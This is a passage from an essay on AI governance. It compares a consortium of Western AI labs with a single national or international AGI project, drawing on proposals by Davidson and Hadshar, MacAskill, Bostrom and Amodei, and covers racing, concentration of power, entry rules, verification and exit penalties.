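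A consortium might also lobby on behalf of all its members. When labs disagree in public, lawmakers hear more than one expert opinion about what is dangerous and what is practical. If the labs settled their differences in private and sent one representative to Congress, lawmakers would find it harder to tell which rules served the public and which served the members.

The consortium could also come to depend on the government for an antitrust exemption, money or secure computing sites. A government that wanted faster progress or military uses could then threaten to withdraw its help. The labs' income from customers would give them some protection that Natcast, the American chip research body that closed in 2025, did not have.

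The effect on China is hard to predict. The VLSI project and Sematech each prompted more cooperation abroad, and Davidson and Hadshar expect a similar reaction if the West combines its AI projects. China might combine its own, try harder to steal American models, or even blockade Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. But a larger American lead would give the United States less reason to hurry. A consortium that only did safety research would probably alarm China less than one that pooled computing power, and it could publish many of its results. The two governments already have some contact on the subject. Amodei mentions White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

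### Compared with a single project

Replacing the Western labs with a single project is the alternative that would do most to end racing between them. Davidson and Hadshar are very unsure whether this would be good, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models widely and would probably work closely with the government. In the worst case, a small group could use it to seize permanent control of the country.

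| Danger | Consortium of separate labs | Single Western project |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western labs | Continues unless the labs accept binding limits | Mostly ends, though teams inside the project may still race |
| One group gains too much power | Smaller, because several labs can build the most capable models | Large |
| The public loses access to the best models | Smaller, because labs compete for customers | Depends on rules that the project might later ignore |
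| Thieves copy a model | Several labs to protect | Fewer targets, but each is more valuable |
| A stronger race with China | Possible, especially if the labs pool computing power | Likely, in Davidson and Hadshar's view |

A consortium avoids much of the danger of concentrated power because its members remain independent. But that independence also leaves each member free to rush, which is the main danger of rivalry. If the labs gave the consortium enough authority to prevent this, it would begin to resemble a single project.

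Davidson and Hadshar also describe intermediate arrangements. A single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let private companies adapt and sell its models. Or the labs could remain separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

The philosopher William MacAskill is more supportive of a single project if several countries control it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built a satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and ban frontier training outside the project.

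The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Every founder would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to take them over. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of its equity, even if they did not join.

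MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead. He would even accept reaching AGI sooner, through training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as otherwise, in return for more control over what happens afterwards. He holds these views tentatively and worries about bureaucracy and abuse of power. A consortium would be much easier to set up, but it could not give its members a monopoly.

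*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), proposes building on existing private companies. People and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AGI companies, which the host government would regulate. Bostrom argues that courts and investors understand corporate property better than they would a new international body. Foreign shareholders would also receive some of the profits, so they might be slightly less eager to race. A project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. Bostrom concedes, however, that people in poor countries could buy very few shares under his model.

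A consortium would fit the version of Bostrom's proposal that involves several companies. He takes no position on whether several companies are better than one, but he recognises that a leading company has less room to pause when others are close behind, and that if it declines to sell a harmful product, another may sell it instead. He also notes that Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from building a rival network, so an international AGI project would need a separate ban on competitors. MacAskill's plan includes one, but Bostrom doubts that the major powers would currently agree to give up their own projects.

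These proposals differ partly because a long lead gives a developer time for safety work but also power over everyone else. Among other safeguards, Davidson and Hadshar suggest making the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. That would limit the leader's power, but it could also leave less time for safety work. Someone who fears a coup more than an accident should prefer labs that are close in capability, provided they can agree to wait while that work is done.

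### Choices that decide the outcome

A consortium would first have to decide how much its members share. Labs could share tests, monitoring methods and warnings but keep their training methods private, so that the leader keeps most of its lead. They would need a rule for research that helps with both safety and training. A neutral institute could assess each such finding first and share it only if it would save more time on safety work than it would take off the leader's lead.

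Entry rules largely determine whether a consortium entrenches its members. The consortium could publish its security and safety requirements, charge fees in proportion to revenue, and let an independent body decide on applications. Back dues like Sematech's would be a mistake, because a young lab could not afford them and its absence would make any joint limit less effective. Members should most want the labs closest to the frontier to join, since those labs determine how long everyone else can safely wait.

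Members also need a way to check that others are keeping their promises. Amodei proposes that each lab give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators. These evaluators could confirm that a lab had completed its tests without telling competitors how capable its models were, which would avoid the danger in the race model. The White House accord also provides for external reviews, but a lab that failed one could carry on, because the accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

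Penalties for leaving are the hardest part to design. Sematech's members could leave and keep what they had learned, but an AI lab that did so during a joint pause could overtake the others while they waited. If a three-month head start were worth $20 billion to the lab, losing a $1 billion deposit would not deter it. Larger penalties might, but they would also make a court more likely to see the agreement as a cartel.

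A government could avoid this problem by setting the limit in law for every lab, whether or not it belonged to the consortium. A lab that left the consortium would lose access to the shared research but would still be bound by the limit. Amodei now supports giving the US government the power to block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk.
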